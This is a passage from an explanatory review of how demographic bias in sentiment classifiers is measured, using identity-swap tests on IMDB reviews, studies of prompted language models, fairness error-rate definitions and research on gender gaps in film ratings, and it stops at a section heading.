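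The way a prompt presents the possible answers also affects a model's results. HELM, a benchmark released in 2022, tested several formats on multiple-choice science questions. The model OPT got 58.6% right when the benchmark scored each answer separately and adjusted for how likely the answer was in general, but only 30.9% when all the answers appeared together in one question. A model from Anthropic did better with the second format (69.6%) than with the first (55.8%). A ranking of models by bias could also depend on the format.

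Souani and colleagues put three solved examples in their IMDB prompt, two positive and one negative, because examples had improved results in their preliminary tests. They used the same three throughout, so a change in examples can't have caused a label to change after a swap. A different set might still have produced a different flip rate, particularly for reviews that were hard for the model to classify.

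Even when a prompted model's probabilities are available, they can be a poor guide to how likely its answers are to be correct. In HELM, the model BLOOM classified about 95% of IMDB reviews correctly, but its probabilities differed from its actual success rates by an average of 0.35. A shift in such a poorly calibrated score is hard to compare with the same shift in a well-calibrated classifier's score.

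### Random answers and refusals

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and may then choose among the words at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable word. If a model gives "positive" a probability of p and draws its answer according to that probability, two runs on the same review will disagree with probability

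2p(1 − p)

If a model gives one of two sentiment labels with probability p for both versions of a review, two independent answers, one for each version, disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 0.2% for p = 0.999 and 9.5% for p = 0.95. A test that compares one answer for each version would count all these disagreements as label flips.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness from a model's output, but not necessarily all of it. In *Bias in the Tails*, a study of résumé summaries, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had their models always choose the most probable word. They still ran every prompt twice, because the software and hardware that run large models are not strictly deterministic.

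Prompted models can also refuse to answer, which a fine-tuned classifier can't do. Suppose an experimenter tests 1,000 pairs of reviews. The model gives both versions the same label in 970 pairs and different labels in ten. In the other 20, it labels the version about a Christian but gives no label for the one about a Muslim. If the experimenter discards those 20 pairs, the flip rate is 10/980, or 1.0%. If refusals count as changed answers, it is 3.0%. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of language models that infer people's demographic groups from their names, uses the term "informative refusal" for a related problem. Refusals that depend on the group a text mentions are a difference in treatment, so leaving them out hides part of the result.

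### Reviews the model may have seen before

The IMDB reviews came from a public website, and anyone has been able to download them with their star ratings since 2011. Developers rarely publish a full list of their training texts, but a large model trained on web pages was very probably trained on many of these reviews, perhaps with their labels.

If a model has memorised reviews from its training data, a swap test could understate its bias. The model might recognise a 200-word review despite one changed name and recall the rating. It could react more strongly to a name in a new review that it had not seen in training. A swap could also disrupt the model's memory of a review and make its answer less accurate, which would look like bias, but changing one word in a long text seems unlikely to do this often.

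Testing a model on reviews written after its training ended ensures that it has not already seen them. *Who Gets Counted?* includes such a test for its name data. Souani and colleagues used the 50,000 original IMDB reviews, so exposure to those reviews in training may have lowered both of their flip rates by an unknown amount.

### How HInter changes a review

The tool that Souani and colleagues built, HInter, looks for intersectional bias, which means unequal treatment of people because of a combination of attributes, such as being both Black and a woman. It works in four steps:

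1. **Find identity words.** HInter searches each review for words in a dictionary, which the researchers extracted from a collection of 150,000 annotations of social media posts and then checked by hand. The dictionary has 116 words for race, 230 for gender and 98 for "body", a category that covers appearance and disability.
2. **Replace them.** A single swap replaces one word, for example "man" with "woman". A combined swap replaces two words from different categories, so "black man" can become "white woman".
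3. **Check the grammar.** A program works out each word's part of speech and its grammatical role in both versions. HInter discards the new version if the structures don't match, as when "his" has become "him". It tolerates small mismatches when a replacement is longer than the original, so "disabled man" can replace "man".
4. **Compare the labels.** The model labels the original and the altered review. If the labels differ, HInter records a bias error.

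The grammar check rejected 97.58% of about 132 million altered texts across IMDB and four collections of legal texts. But it tests only whether the new word fits the sentence, not whether the sentence still expresses the same opinion.

HInter also replaces only the words it finds in the dictionary, so someone described as a "woman" in an altered review may still be "he" in the next sentence. BiasFinder, by contrast, tracks every reference to a person.

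### Two published examples

Souani and colleagues show two IMDB reviews in which two word changes together altered GPT-3.5's label, although neither did so alone. The first review calls *The Aristocats* "so funny and cute" and says that not many people have seen it. HInter changed "people" to "non-masculine people" and "cute" to "manly", and the label went from positive to negative.

"Cute" is a compliment here, and it describes the film, not a person. "Manly" is an odd word for a cartoon about cats, and a reader could take it as sarcasm. The altered review therefore expresses a different opinion, and a classifier that responds to the difference is working correctly. The change passed the grammar check because both words are adjectives in the same position.

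The other review mentions a special heaven for "people who make the world laugh" and says that British moviegoers will recognise "the fat one from Cannon and Ball". HInter changed "people" to "trans women" and "British" to "Pakistani". GPT-3.5 labelled the original negative and the altered version positive. This swap does not change the praise or criticism, so it is a better test than the first. But it does change the facts, because Cannon and Ball were a British comedy duo whom British audiences were especially likely to know. It also limits the heaven to trans women, while the original included everyone who makes the world laugh.

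In both examples, the original says "people" and the altered version names a particular group. The examples can't show whether GPT-3.5 treats trans women differently from other women, because HInter compared each altered review only with the original, not with a version naming another group. The comparison also doesn't use the star ratings, so a label flip may correct a mistake GPT-3.5 made on the original review.

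The two examples show that the dictionary and the grammar check allow serious errors, but they are too few to estimate how many of the flips are faulty. The researchers presumably chose them as good illustrations of what the tool finds.

### What the flip rates measure

The next table compares IMDB with the four legal tasks. The accuracy column gives GPT-3.5's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned labels. For tasks with exactly one label per text, like IMDB, this version of F1 equals ordinary accuracy.

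| Task | Possible labels | Changed by combined swaps: Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | Four types of fine-tuned model | GPT-3.5's accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 2 | 3.52% | 7.12% | – | 92.9% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 14 | 12.32% | 21.32% | 1.02–4.76% | 53.4% |
| European human rights cases | 11 | 51.74% | 59.03% | 3.75–5.10% | 63.1% |
| Contract clauses | 100 | 25.35% | 7.04% | 0–1.05% | 66.8% |
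| EU laws | 100 | 89.62% | 91.00% | 19.02–22.97% | 30.6% |

GPT-3.5 changed its classification of nine EU laws out of ten when identity words were swapped, more likely because its answers were unstable than because it was prejudiced. It had to choose several topics from a list of 100, did so badly, and probably gave a slightly different selection after almost any edit. HInter has no comparison with swaps of ordinary words, so this general instability cannot be subtracted from its results.

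Instability should be a smaller problem on IMDB, where the models were accurate and had only two labels to choose from. Fine-tuned models changed their answers less often than prompted models on every legal task, but Souani and colleagues did not fine-tune any models for IMDB. Comparing their results with BiasFinder's can't show whether fine-tuning has the same effect there, because BiasFinder replaced one ordinary name with another, while HInter inserts words like "non-masculine".

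The two IMDB rates may not be fully comparable with each other either. The study reports a combined rate of 5.43% for the two models, which is possible only if GPT-3.5 had about 13% more tests than Llama 2. The study does not explain the difference, but Llama 2 may have refused some tests or given unusable answers.

### Single and combined swaps

Souani and colleagues call a flip "hidden" if it appears after a combined swap but not after either swap alone. On IMDB, 28.38% of Llama 2's flips and 28.03% of GPT-3.5's were hidden. Multiplying these shares by the flip rates shows that hidden flips occurred in about 1% of Llama 2's combined tests and 2% of GPT-3.5's.

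A hidden flip doesn't prove that a model treats a combination of identities in a special way. Suppose a review has a score of 0.53 and each of two swaps lowers it by 0.02. Either swap alone gives 0.51, which is still positive, but both together give 0.49. The label flips even though each swap lowers the score by the same amount with or without the other. An experimenter would need the scores, or many more labels for each combination, to detect a real interaction. Replacing two unrelated words would also produce some hidden flips, because two edits disturb a text more than one does.

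The study gives no single-swap rate for IMDB alone. Over all five datasets, single swaps changed the output in 9.33% of cases and combined swaps in 14.61%. For GPT-3.5, the rate was higher for single swaps (21.71%) than for combined swaps (17.26%). These averages depend on how many tests came from each dataset, so they can't show whether combined swaps cause more changes in output.

The researchers also conclude that testing single swaps misses five times as many cases as testing combined swaps. They found 57,160 combined swaps that changed the output when no matching single swap did, and 11,705 single swaps that changed it when no matching combined swap did. But HInter found far more changes from combined swaps overall (336,348, compared with 70,630 from single swaps), because two lists of words can form so many combinations. As shares of those totals, the two figures are almost the same,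 at 17.0% and 16.6%.

### How well the study controlled randomness and grammar

When Souani and colleagues describe the experiment, they mention a temperature of zero only for Llama 2. In their ethics statement, they describe this setting as a precaution for the pretrained models in general, which would include GPT-3.5. They also write that they turned off random sampling, and that they limited the GPT-3.5 tests to about a day so that OpenAI was less likely to update the model during the experiment. They probably controlled GPT-3.5's randomness, but the two descriptions don't match.

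The HInter paper reports no repeated runs on unchanged reviews, so we don't know how often either model changes its answer to the same text. This matters more than usual because HInter stores one answer for each original review and compares every altered version with it. If GPT-3.5 gave an unusual answer to the original, every altered version with the usual answer would count as a bias error. A few reviews with unstable answers and many dictionary words could account for a large share of the flips.

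The evidence that the altered texts are grammatical comes entirely from the legal datasets. The researchers ran about 68,000 altered texts and 10,000 originals through Grammarly, a commercial writing checker. For combined swaps, the altered texts scored 79.50% on average and the originals 78.73%. They chose legal texts because these are longer and more complex than film reviews. But legal texts may be an easier test, because one bad word has little effect on a long document's score and formal legal prose has few of the jokes, fragments and misspellings found in IMDB reviews. Grammarly would also probably miss phrases that are grammatical but odd, such as "manly" cartoon.

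### Identity swaps in general benchmarks

Before HInter, two general benchmarks had made identity swaps part of routine testing. Dynaboard, an online platform launched in 2021 to compare language models, checked how often a model's prediction stayed the same when a name or gendered word changed. HELM followed in 2022. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, its original version tested 30 models from 12 organisations and measured fairness, accuracy and five other qualities.

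HELM altered its test texts, including the IMDB reviews, in three ways to measure fairness. It replaced names associated with one racial group, changed gendered words such as pronouns, and added features of African American English to text in Standard American English. The dialect change alters cues about the reviewer rather than the people in the review, unlike the first two changes and the other IMDB swap experiments.

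Nine models classified about 95% of the original IMDB reviews correctly. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, was tested with the fairness changes and with separate changes to spelling and formatting, and lost less than one percentage point after each. GPT-NeoX lost more after the spelling and formatting changes, falling from 94.8% to 91.2%. *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking* (2023) used HELM's non-demographic changes and found that they lowered the accuracy of another model, GLM, by 0.2% to 2.1% on IMDB. HELM's discussion of IMDB describes only one drop from the fairness changes, and it is no larger than the effect of ordinary typing errors.

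The fairness changes had a much larger effect on toxic comment detection, where text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 66.8% to 46.3%. Its predictions for many of these comments were uncertain even before the changes, whereas most film reviews make the reviewer's opinion clear.

A fall in accuracy is not the same as a shift towards one group. Take two invented models that each label 1,000 reviews before and after an experimenter changes the male characters into women:

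| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews that lose a correct positive label | 10 | 10 |
| Negative reviews that lose a wrong positive label | 10 | 0 |
| Negative reviews that gain a wrong positive label | 0 | 10 |
| Change in accuracy | 0 | −2 points |
| Change in the number of positive labels | −20 | 0 |

Model A rates films about women more negatively, but its accuracy stays the same because its new errors and corrections cancel out. Model B becomes less accurate without a bias toward either gender. HELM's accuracy figures would need a breakdown by original label and direction of change to distinguish the two models.

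HELM also tested whether models change their label when they should, using IMDB reviews that people had edited to reverse the opinion. GLM's accuracy dropped from 95.6% on the originals to 86.9% on this test, compared with a loss of 1.7 points from the spelling and formatting changes. Without such a test, a model that answers "positive" to everything would look perfectly fair, since no swap could change its label.

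HELM won't provide results for new models, because the project has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026.

### Newer models on other texts

No published study appears to have tested models newer than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on IMDB reviews with swapped identities. The closest evidence comes from shorter texts.

Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify 50 chat messages as positive, negative or neutral. They made different kinds of small changes to the messages and counted how often the answer changed when it should have stayed the same. The table gives the failures out of 50 for prompts with zero, one and several solved examples, in that order.

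| Change to the message | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gender or nationality added | 7, 8, 7 | 5, 7, 5 |
| Name inserted in place of a pronoun | 7, 7, 7 | 5, 4, 5 |
| Word replaced by a synonym | 8, 7, 6 | 8, 9, 8 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 8, 8, 9 | 7, 5, 4 |

Demographic changes caused about as many failures as typing errors and synonyms. The solved examples made little difference to the demographic failures. With only 50 messages, a gap of two or three failures could easily be chance.

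The researchers suggest that the models may stereotype women's opinions about traffic. The models labeled "The traffic is heavy" negative but "She thinks the traffic is heavy" neutral. However, the second sentence reports somebody's belief instead of complaining about the traffic, which is a good reason to call it neutral. A version with "He thinks" would have shown whether gender mattered, but the study doesn't include one.

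Racharak and colleagues list the number of correct answers to the original messages separately for each kind of change. With several solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's total ranged from 43 to 46, although the messages and the prompt should have been the same each time. Small differences in the paper's accuracy figures may therefore be noise.

Kardkovács and colleagues tested three small language models on the sentences they had written to test the 14 public sentiment models. The percentages are the shares of cases in which the results differed between groups.

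| Attribute | Average of the 14 sentiment models | Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 11.0% | 10.2% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Nationality | 14.4% | 11.6% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Religion | 17.0% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 7.2% |
| Sexual orientation | 17.2% | 19.2% | 21.8% | 9.6% |
| Disability | 20.5% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10.4% |

Disability had the highest average failure rate among the 14 sentiment models, but one of the lowest for Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. A developer can't assume that a prompted model has the same weaknesses as the classifier it replaces. On the older Equity Evaluation Corpus, the three language models failed between 0.5% and 5.2% of the gender and race cases. The study doesn't report their accuracy, so it is unclear whether a model with a low failure rate treats groups fairly or just gives the same answer to everything.

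Other researchers have measured the sentiment of a model's replies when someone mentions an identity, rather than asking the model to judge sentiment. *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) compared replies from GPT-4 and Llama 3 and found that Llama 3's tone changed more often. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025) used fine-tuned BERT classifiers to label the replies as positive or negative. With a method like this, bias in the classifier can look like bias in the model. If the reply repeats the word "deaf" and the BERT classifier scores that word as negative, the label may change even though the model answered everyone in the same tone.

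### Names in résumé summaries

Nghiem and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty. They built 1,073 artificial résumés and gave each one names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Four language models (GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen) then summarised how well the applicant suited a job. The researchers measured the sentiment of the nearly one million summaries with VADER, which looks words up in a list.

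The models were instructed to call every applicant "they". The first name was missing from 99.6% of the summaries, and none contained a surname or a gendered pronoun. VADER's scores could therefore hardly reflect the identities themselves, and any difference in the scores had to come from how the models described the applicants.

The average sentiment for any two groups differed by less than 0.01 on VADER's scale from −1 to 1. For Llama and Gemma, the differences were statistically significant, but only because the study was so large. The wording of the summaries depended slightly on the name. Two summaries of the same résumé shared fewer words when the names were different than when the name was the same.

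The sentiment result, like the signed shift, is a difference between averages, so it can be tiny even if individual summaries change in both directions. Nghiem and colleagues found that the evaluative sentences varied most at the extremes, and that this made decisions in a simulated hiring process unstable without consistently favouring one group. Similarly, the scores from Jentzsch and Turan's classifiers still moved after balanced training, but in no consistent direction. The figure of 0.01 can't serve as an estimate for film reviews, because the résumé models were writing text, not judging the sentiment of someone else's.

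### Telling a model to ignore identity

If a prompted model reacts to identity words, the simplest remedy would be to add "ignore the person's race and gender" to the prompt. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this remedy on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They wrote 65 scenarios, each in eight versions with different combinations of race and gender and one version with neither. They gave the scenarios to GPT-4.1 and to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model.

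The measure was the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", which is the same kind of quantity as z, the number that a sentiment classifier converts into a score. Adding race and gender changed it by an average of 1.34 for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1, ignoring direction. An increase of 3.85 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 98%. Overall, both models were more favourable to Black people, and Qwen was also more favourable to women.

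The researchers then added instructions to the prompt. The next table shows the average distance from the model's decision when it had no information about race and gender.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, but every instruction moved the models' decisions further from those they made without the demographic information. Part of this shift came from a change across all groups in how likely the models were to answer "yes". Measuring only the gap between groups would miss this.

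The method that worked was to send a version of the text without race and gender to a fresh copy of the model and give the first copy the result. The models could also do this themselves with a tool, but when Christian and Mazor told them to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it in only 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. When they did use it, they sometimes left clues in the text. GPT-4.1 kept a gendered pronoun in 33% of the versions it sent, and Qwen in 78%.

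A company could remove names and pronouns from a review before asking a model for its sentiment, which would stop them from affecting the model's answer. It would also remove evidence of the sentiment in some reviews, such as one that expresses an opinion by comparing a newcomer to Meryl Streep. Nobody appears to have tried this on film reviews.

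## Comparing unaltered reviews that mention different groups

Swapping names or pronouns in a review can break the text, and a classifier may react to the damage. An observational study avoids this by using unaltered reviews. The researcher sorts the reviews by the group they mention, runs a classifier on all of them and compares the results. However, the two sets of reviews differ in much more than a few words. They discuss different films and have different authors, and one set may contain more praise.

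### Error rates and base rates

Because the IMDB reviews have labels based on star ratings, a researcher can count a classifier's mistakes as well as its positive labels. Three measures are useful, each calculated separately for every group:

- **False positive rate:** the share of truly negative reviews that the classifier labels positive.
- **False negative rate:** the share of truly positive reviews that it labels negative.
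- **Accuracy:** the share of all reviews that it labels correctly.

Predictions are group-dependent if the false positive rate or the false negative rate differs between groups, because the classifier then treats reviews with the same true label differently. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) uses the term "equalized odds" for the absence of such differences. It also describes "disparate impact", a simpler measure that compares only how often each group gets a positive prediction.

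An invented example shows how the simpler measure can mislead. Of 1,000 reviews that mention women, 45% are truly positive, and of 1,000 that mention men, 55% are. In each group, the classifier mislabels 10% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones.

| | Reviews mentioning women | Reviews mentioning men |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 450 | 550 |
| Truly negative | 550 | 450 |
| Positive reviews labelled positive | 405 | 495 |
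| Negative reviews labelled positive | 55 | 45 |
| All reviews labelled positive | 460 (46%) | 540 (54%) |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The classifier labels 46% of one group and 54% of the other positive, but the gap of 8 points involves no group-dependent error. If a is the false positive rate, b the false negative rate and p the share of truly positive reviews (the base rate), then

share labelled positive = a + p(1 − a − b)

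When both groups have the same error rates a and b, the gap in predictions equals the gap in base rates times 1 − a − b, which here is 10 × 0.8 = 8 points. With a perfect classifier, the gap would be the full 10 points.

Equal shares of positive labels can be a sign of unfairness. A computer science lecture from UT Austin gives the example of two groups whose film reviews are 50% and 60% positive. A classifier that labels 50% of each group's reviews positive is unfair to the second group, however accurate it is.

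Accuracy can also differ between groups when error rates are the same. If the classifier in the example had a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 5% for everyone, it would correctly classify 89.5% of the reviews mentioning women and 90.5% of those mentioning men. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) describes a case in which error rates are identical but accuracy for one group is only 71%, because its lower base rate leads to more false positives.

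A classifier can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them differently. If half the reviews in each group are positive, it could mislabel 15% of the positive reviews and 5% of the negative reviews that mention women, with those rates reversed for men, and still be 90% accurate for both.

### Ratings of films led by women

In IMDB, reviews about women are slightly less likely to be positive than reviews about men. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* sorted the reviews using lists of words such as "she", "mother" and "wife" for women and "he", "father" and "husband" for men. Of the 9,790 reviews it could assign to one gender, 52% of those about women were positive, compared with 55% of those about men. With the error rates in the table above, this difference alone would create a gap of 2.4 percentage points in the share of reviews predicted to be positive. In the 462 film-review sentences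 the study used for testing, sentences about women were more likely to be positive, at 61% compared with 50% for men.

Much larger datasets exist for ratings without text. Stroube and Waguespack (2024), in *Status and consensus*, analysed 383 million ratings that IMDb users gave to 4,012 films released in American cinemas between 1992 and 2018. Films with a female lead averaged 6.39 out of 10 and those with a male lead 6.61. Adjusting for genre, release date, studio, number of opening cinemas, and the amount of violence, sex and swearing narrowed the gap to 0.17 points. It was 0.27 points among male raters and 0.06 among female raters.

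The female-led films may have been slightly worse, as Stroube and Waguespack acknowledge. They argue that hidden differences between films can't explain why men penalized the female-led films by 0.21 points more than women did, since men and women rated the same films. But men and women may like different things about a film, and the genre categories only roughly account for those differences.

To separate the lead's gender from the content, the researchers had ChatGPT write 20 short plots without gendered words, then told 804 people that the lead would be a man or a woman, chosen at random. Among participants who said they would probably watch the film, men disagreed with each other more about female-led films than male-led ones, while women's level of disagreement was about the same for both. According to Maryland Today, participants were also less willing to watch the female-led films.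 The experiment is better evidence that gender itself matters, but imagining a film from a four-sentence plot is very different from reviewing one.

Aguiar (2026), in *Bad Apples on Rotten Tomatoes*, found that professional critics scored female-led films 0.99 points higher than male-led films with similar characteristics on a scale from 10 to 100, while IMDb users scored them 2.55 points lower. The users' penalty equals about 0.26 points on the ordinary ten-point scale, somewhat more than Stroube and Waguespack's estimate. It fell to 0.16 points when Aguiar counted every film with a woman among its three top-billed actors as female-led.

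Aguiar separated Rotten Tomatoes reviewers whose ticket purchases the site had verified from all other reviewers. Relative to critics, unverified reviewers marked female-led films down by 4.28 points out of 100. Verified reviewers marked them down by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. Aguiar concludes that a selected group of reviewers causes the gap, not a general bias against films with prominent women. However, the 95% confidence interval for verified reviewers runs from about −4.0 to +3.1, so they could also be marking these films down substantially.

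Aguiar also ran three sentiment tools on nearly 400,000 unaltered Rotten Tomatoes reviews. One of them, LIWC, counts words from a list of negative terms. The next table shows how sentiment towards female-led films differed from that towards male-led films, relative to the same difference among critics.

| Tool | Scale | Unverified reviewers | Verified reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −1 to 1, higher is more positive | −0.045 | 0.002 (not significant) |
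| TextBlob | −1 to 1, higher is more positive | −0.025 | −0.006 (not significant) |
| LIWC | 0 to 100, higher is more negative | 0.15 (not significant) | −0.13 (not significant) |

The unverified reviewers also gave these films lower ratings, so their lower VADER scores may be accurate, although the scores alone might suggest that VADER was biased against women. The comparison with critics also cancels out any constant effect of a word like "actress" on the scores, provided that critics and the public use it equally often. The VADER result is consistent with Aguiar's conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the 95% confidence interval for verified reviewers includes a drop more than three-quarters as large as the one among unverified reviewers.

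Results from other studies are less consistent. In *Polvo de estrellas*, Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2026) found that Spanish critics, especially men, gave lower ratings to films directed by women. The penalty was smaller at outlets that allowed half stars. Aguiar's result for critics concerns lead actors, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

*Leading Ladies, Lagging Ratings?* (Litina, Mavropoulos and Zanaj, 2025) found that, across about 5,000 films, audience ratings were lower and awards more common when women had the first two leading roles. Its main measure is the number of users who gave a film at least 8 out of 10, which can be lower because fewer people rated the film. The study controls for the number of male and female raters, but the result is still hard to compare with an average rating.

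In *On-Screen Inertia*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and colleagues (2026) report no consistent penalty for diverse casts in the box office returns or audience ratings of American films from 1900 to 2024. There could still be a small penalty in recent decades that doesn't hold across the whole period.

### Sexist language in professional reviews

Doughman and Khreich (2025), in *Beyond the spotlight*, examined the wording of 17,165 professional reviews of 2,544 films. They calculated the share of women among each film's first-billed actor, director and writer, so their term "female-dominated cast" covers directors and writers as well as actors. Fine-tuned language models scored about 735,000 sentences for hostile sexism, which is open aggression towards women, and benevolent sexism, which idealises women as fragile and in need of protection. The average hostile score was 149% higher for films with women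 in all three roles than for films with men in all three, and the average benevolent score was 44% higher.

The 149% refers to the average score, not the number of sexist sentences, and hostile scores were low to begin with. Both kinds of sexism are about women by definition, so a review that mentions no women can hardly contain either. Some of the increase would therefore occur even if critics always wrote about women in the same way. The models, which were trained on sources such as Quora and Twitter, may also have learned to associate the word "she" with sexism.

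The scores can also reflect a film's plot rather than the reviewer's opinion. Doughman and Khreich left out their results on dehumanising language because most of it described events in the films. A plot summary in which a husband insults his wife could also raise the hostile score, and hostile scores were highest for romances. The study shows that the language differs, but it doesn't measure whether the reviews are less favourable.

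Doughman and Khreich also cite two earlier studies of critics' ratings. Among the 566 American films in one study, those with a Black lead and an all-white supporting cast got ratings about 6% lower. In the other study, critics' scores for 975 films did not depend on whether a film passed the Bechdel test, which requires two named women to talk to each other about something other than a man.

### Other differences between the groups

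Genre could easily produce a difference between reviews about women and reviews about men. *Beyond Parity* (2017) reports that, among 6,040 users of the film recommendation site MovieLens, women gave musicals an average rating of 3.79 out of 5 and men gave them 3.58, while both gave action films 3.45. Men rated about 83 action films each, and women rated 52. If female characters appear more often in romances, and a classifier misclassifies reviews of romances because of their irony, its errors will appear to be caused by the references to women.

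Differences in the films' period and quality also affect the comparison. Doughman and Khreich found that women's share of first-billed roles rose from around 10% in the 1960s to 30% in the 2010s, so reviews about men cover more old films, which people may seek out because they are classics. In Stroube and Waguespack's data, female-led films opened on fewer screens (1,704 on average, compared with 2,026) and earned less.

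The reviewers are not a random sample of viewers either. Women gave 25.6% of IMDb ratings for female-led films but 18% for male-led ones, according to Aguiar. *The Good, the Bad and the Picky* found that experienced users of IMDb and MovieLens rated more than 98% of films more strictly than novices did. AlphaGalileo's *Gender Rating Gap in Online Reviews Study Reveals* describes research suggesting that dissatisfied women are especially reluctant to post reviews, which would make women's published reviews more favourable than women's opinions overall. Editors decide which films professional critics review. The Outline reports a study by Lauzen in which 38% of male reviewers and 52% of female reviewers made only positive comments about female directors, but Lauzen acknowledges that assignments may explain part of the gap.

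Most reviews also can't be assigned to a single group. The keyword method in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* left out about 40,000 of the 50,000 IMDB reviews, presumably because many of them mention both men and women. The remaining fifth may be unusual, for instance shorter or limited to one performance. Keywords don't show whom a review is about. "My wife fell asleep" counts as a reference to a woman, even in a review of a film with an all-male cast.

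A researcher can reduce these problems by comparing reviews of the same film with the same star rating. But reviewers still choose whom to mention. Someone may name only the lead actress because her performance was the best or worst thing in the film.

### When the star rating is biased

All three error measures treat the star rating as the truth. The IMDB dataset leaves out reviews rated 5 or 6, so a reviewer who gives a film 4 instead of 5 because the hero is a woman adds a negative review to the dataset, and one who gives it 6 instead of 7 removes a positive review. If a typical film's ratings follow a bell curve with the average spread that Stroube and Waguespack report, lowering them all by 0.17 points would move at most about 4% of them below any one cut-off.

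Whether a classifier should reproduce such a rating depends on what the reviewer wrote. If the text is as harsh as the rating, "negative" is the correct label. Even a perfectly accurate classifier can therefore pass the reviewer's prejudice on to anyone who uses its output to judge the film. Equal error rates don't rule this out, because they only show that the classifier reproduces the star labels equally well for both groups.

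The text may also be more favourable than the rating. Waguespack told Maryland Today that some men's ratings "may not reflect their belief about the quality of the product at all". For example, 500 of 1,000 reviews of films about women might have favourable texts. If 30 of those 500 have a rating of 4 or lower because the reviewers dislike female heroes, the dataset would contain 470 positive and 530 negative labels.

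A classifier that understands every text correctly will label 500 reviews positive. Its 30 apparent mistakes give it a false positive rate of 30/530, or 5.7%. If reviews about men have no such mismatches, its false positive rate for them is zero, and it seems biased in favour of women. A classifier that has learned to match the prejudiced ratings will make no apparent mistakes and seem fair.

Independent readers could label the texts without seeing the ratings, ideally with names and pronouns hidden. This would reveal mismatches between text and rating, but not prejudice that had shaped the text itself.

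### Published error rates

No published study appears to give false positive and false negative rates for whole IMDB reviews by the group they mention. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* comes closest, but it tested fairness on the 462 sentences instead of whole reviews. Only about 74 of those sentences are negative ones about women, and about 134 are negative ones about men. If a classifier mislabels 20% of these negative sentences, a difference of up to about 12 points between the false positive rates for women and men could be due to chance.

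The same study's results for toxic comments show how much an observational gap can depend on the texts. The study compared how often three classifiers detected toxic comments about different groups, first in the original comments and then in a balanced set that also included copies with the identities swapped. The table gives the range of the gaps across the classifiers, in percentage points.

| Attribute | Gap in original comments | Gap in balanced set |
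|---|---|---|
| Gender | 8.1–11.1 | 3.1–3.8 |
| Race | 1.7–12.7 | 0.2–1.1 |
| Religion | 2.7–6.0 | 6.2–16.0 |

For gender and race, most of the gap disappeared once every group had the same comments, so it probably came from differences between the comments. For religion, the gap grew for all three classifiers, apparently because the original comments had hidden part of their reaction to religious terms. An observational gap can therefore overstate or understate how much a classifier reacts to the group terms, and its size alone isn't enough to tell which.

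*Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (2026) tested a language model on unaltered newspaper passages. The model was worse at detecting positive sentiment when a passage referred to a group of people, such as "Germans" (F1 score of 0.29), than when a nationality described something else, as in "German politics" (0.48). This would make coverage of those groups look less favourable than it was, but the result is not a comparison between nationalities.

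A classifier with high overall accuracy can still have unequal error rates across groups. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four large language models each scored at least 95% in balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful texts) on a hate-speech test. Yet replacing only the group named in a hateful sentence template reversed one model's classification for 10.5% of the templates and another's for 0.9%.

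Several studies report sentiment or emotion errors by gender, but they group texts by the author's gender, so they don't show how a classifier treats a review that mentions a woman. *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis* found that classifiers were more accurate on hotel and restaurant reviews by women than on those by men. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) also found higher error rates on texts by men for every type of model it tested.

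Anyone could calculate the missing error rates from the public IMDB files, but the comparison would miss small differences. If the single-gender reviews are split evenly between the training and test halves, the test half has about 630 negative reviews about women and 1,590 about men. With error rates near 10%, a difference in false positive rates would have to exceed about 2.8 points to be distinguishable from chance. Jentzsch and Turan could detect average shifts of a few hundredths of a point in the score because they compared two versions of each review.

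## Whether a shift can be attributed to a protected attribute

Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 0.62 when the hero is called James and 0.58 when he is called Jamal. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier is biased against Black men, but the experiment shows only that one text scored lower than another. The conclusion about Black men depends on five further claims:

1. The score does not move this much for unrelated reasons, such as randomness or a reaction to any edit at all.
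2. Both versions express the same opinion, so they should have the same score.
3. The difference holds for names common among Black and white men in general, not just for Jamal and James.
4. The two sets of names differ only in race, and not also in popularity, age or social class.
5. The score moves in the same direction when a review signals race in some other way.

Few experiments on film reviews tested more than one or two of these claims. Researchers have run tests on other kinds of text, many of them in 2026, and found that each claim can fail.

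### When a score should change

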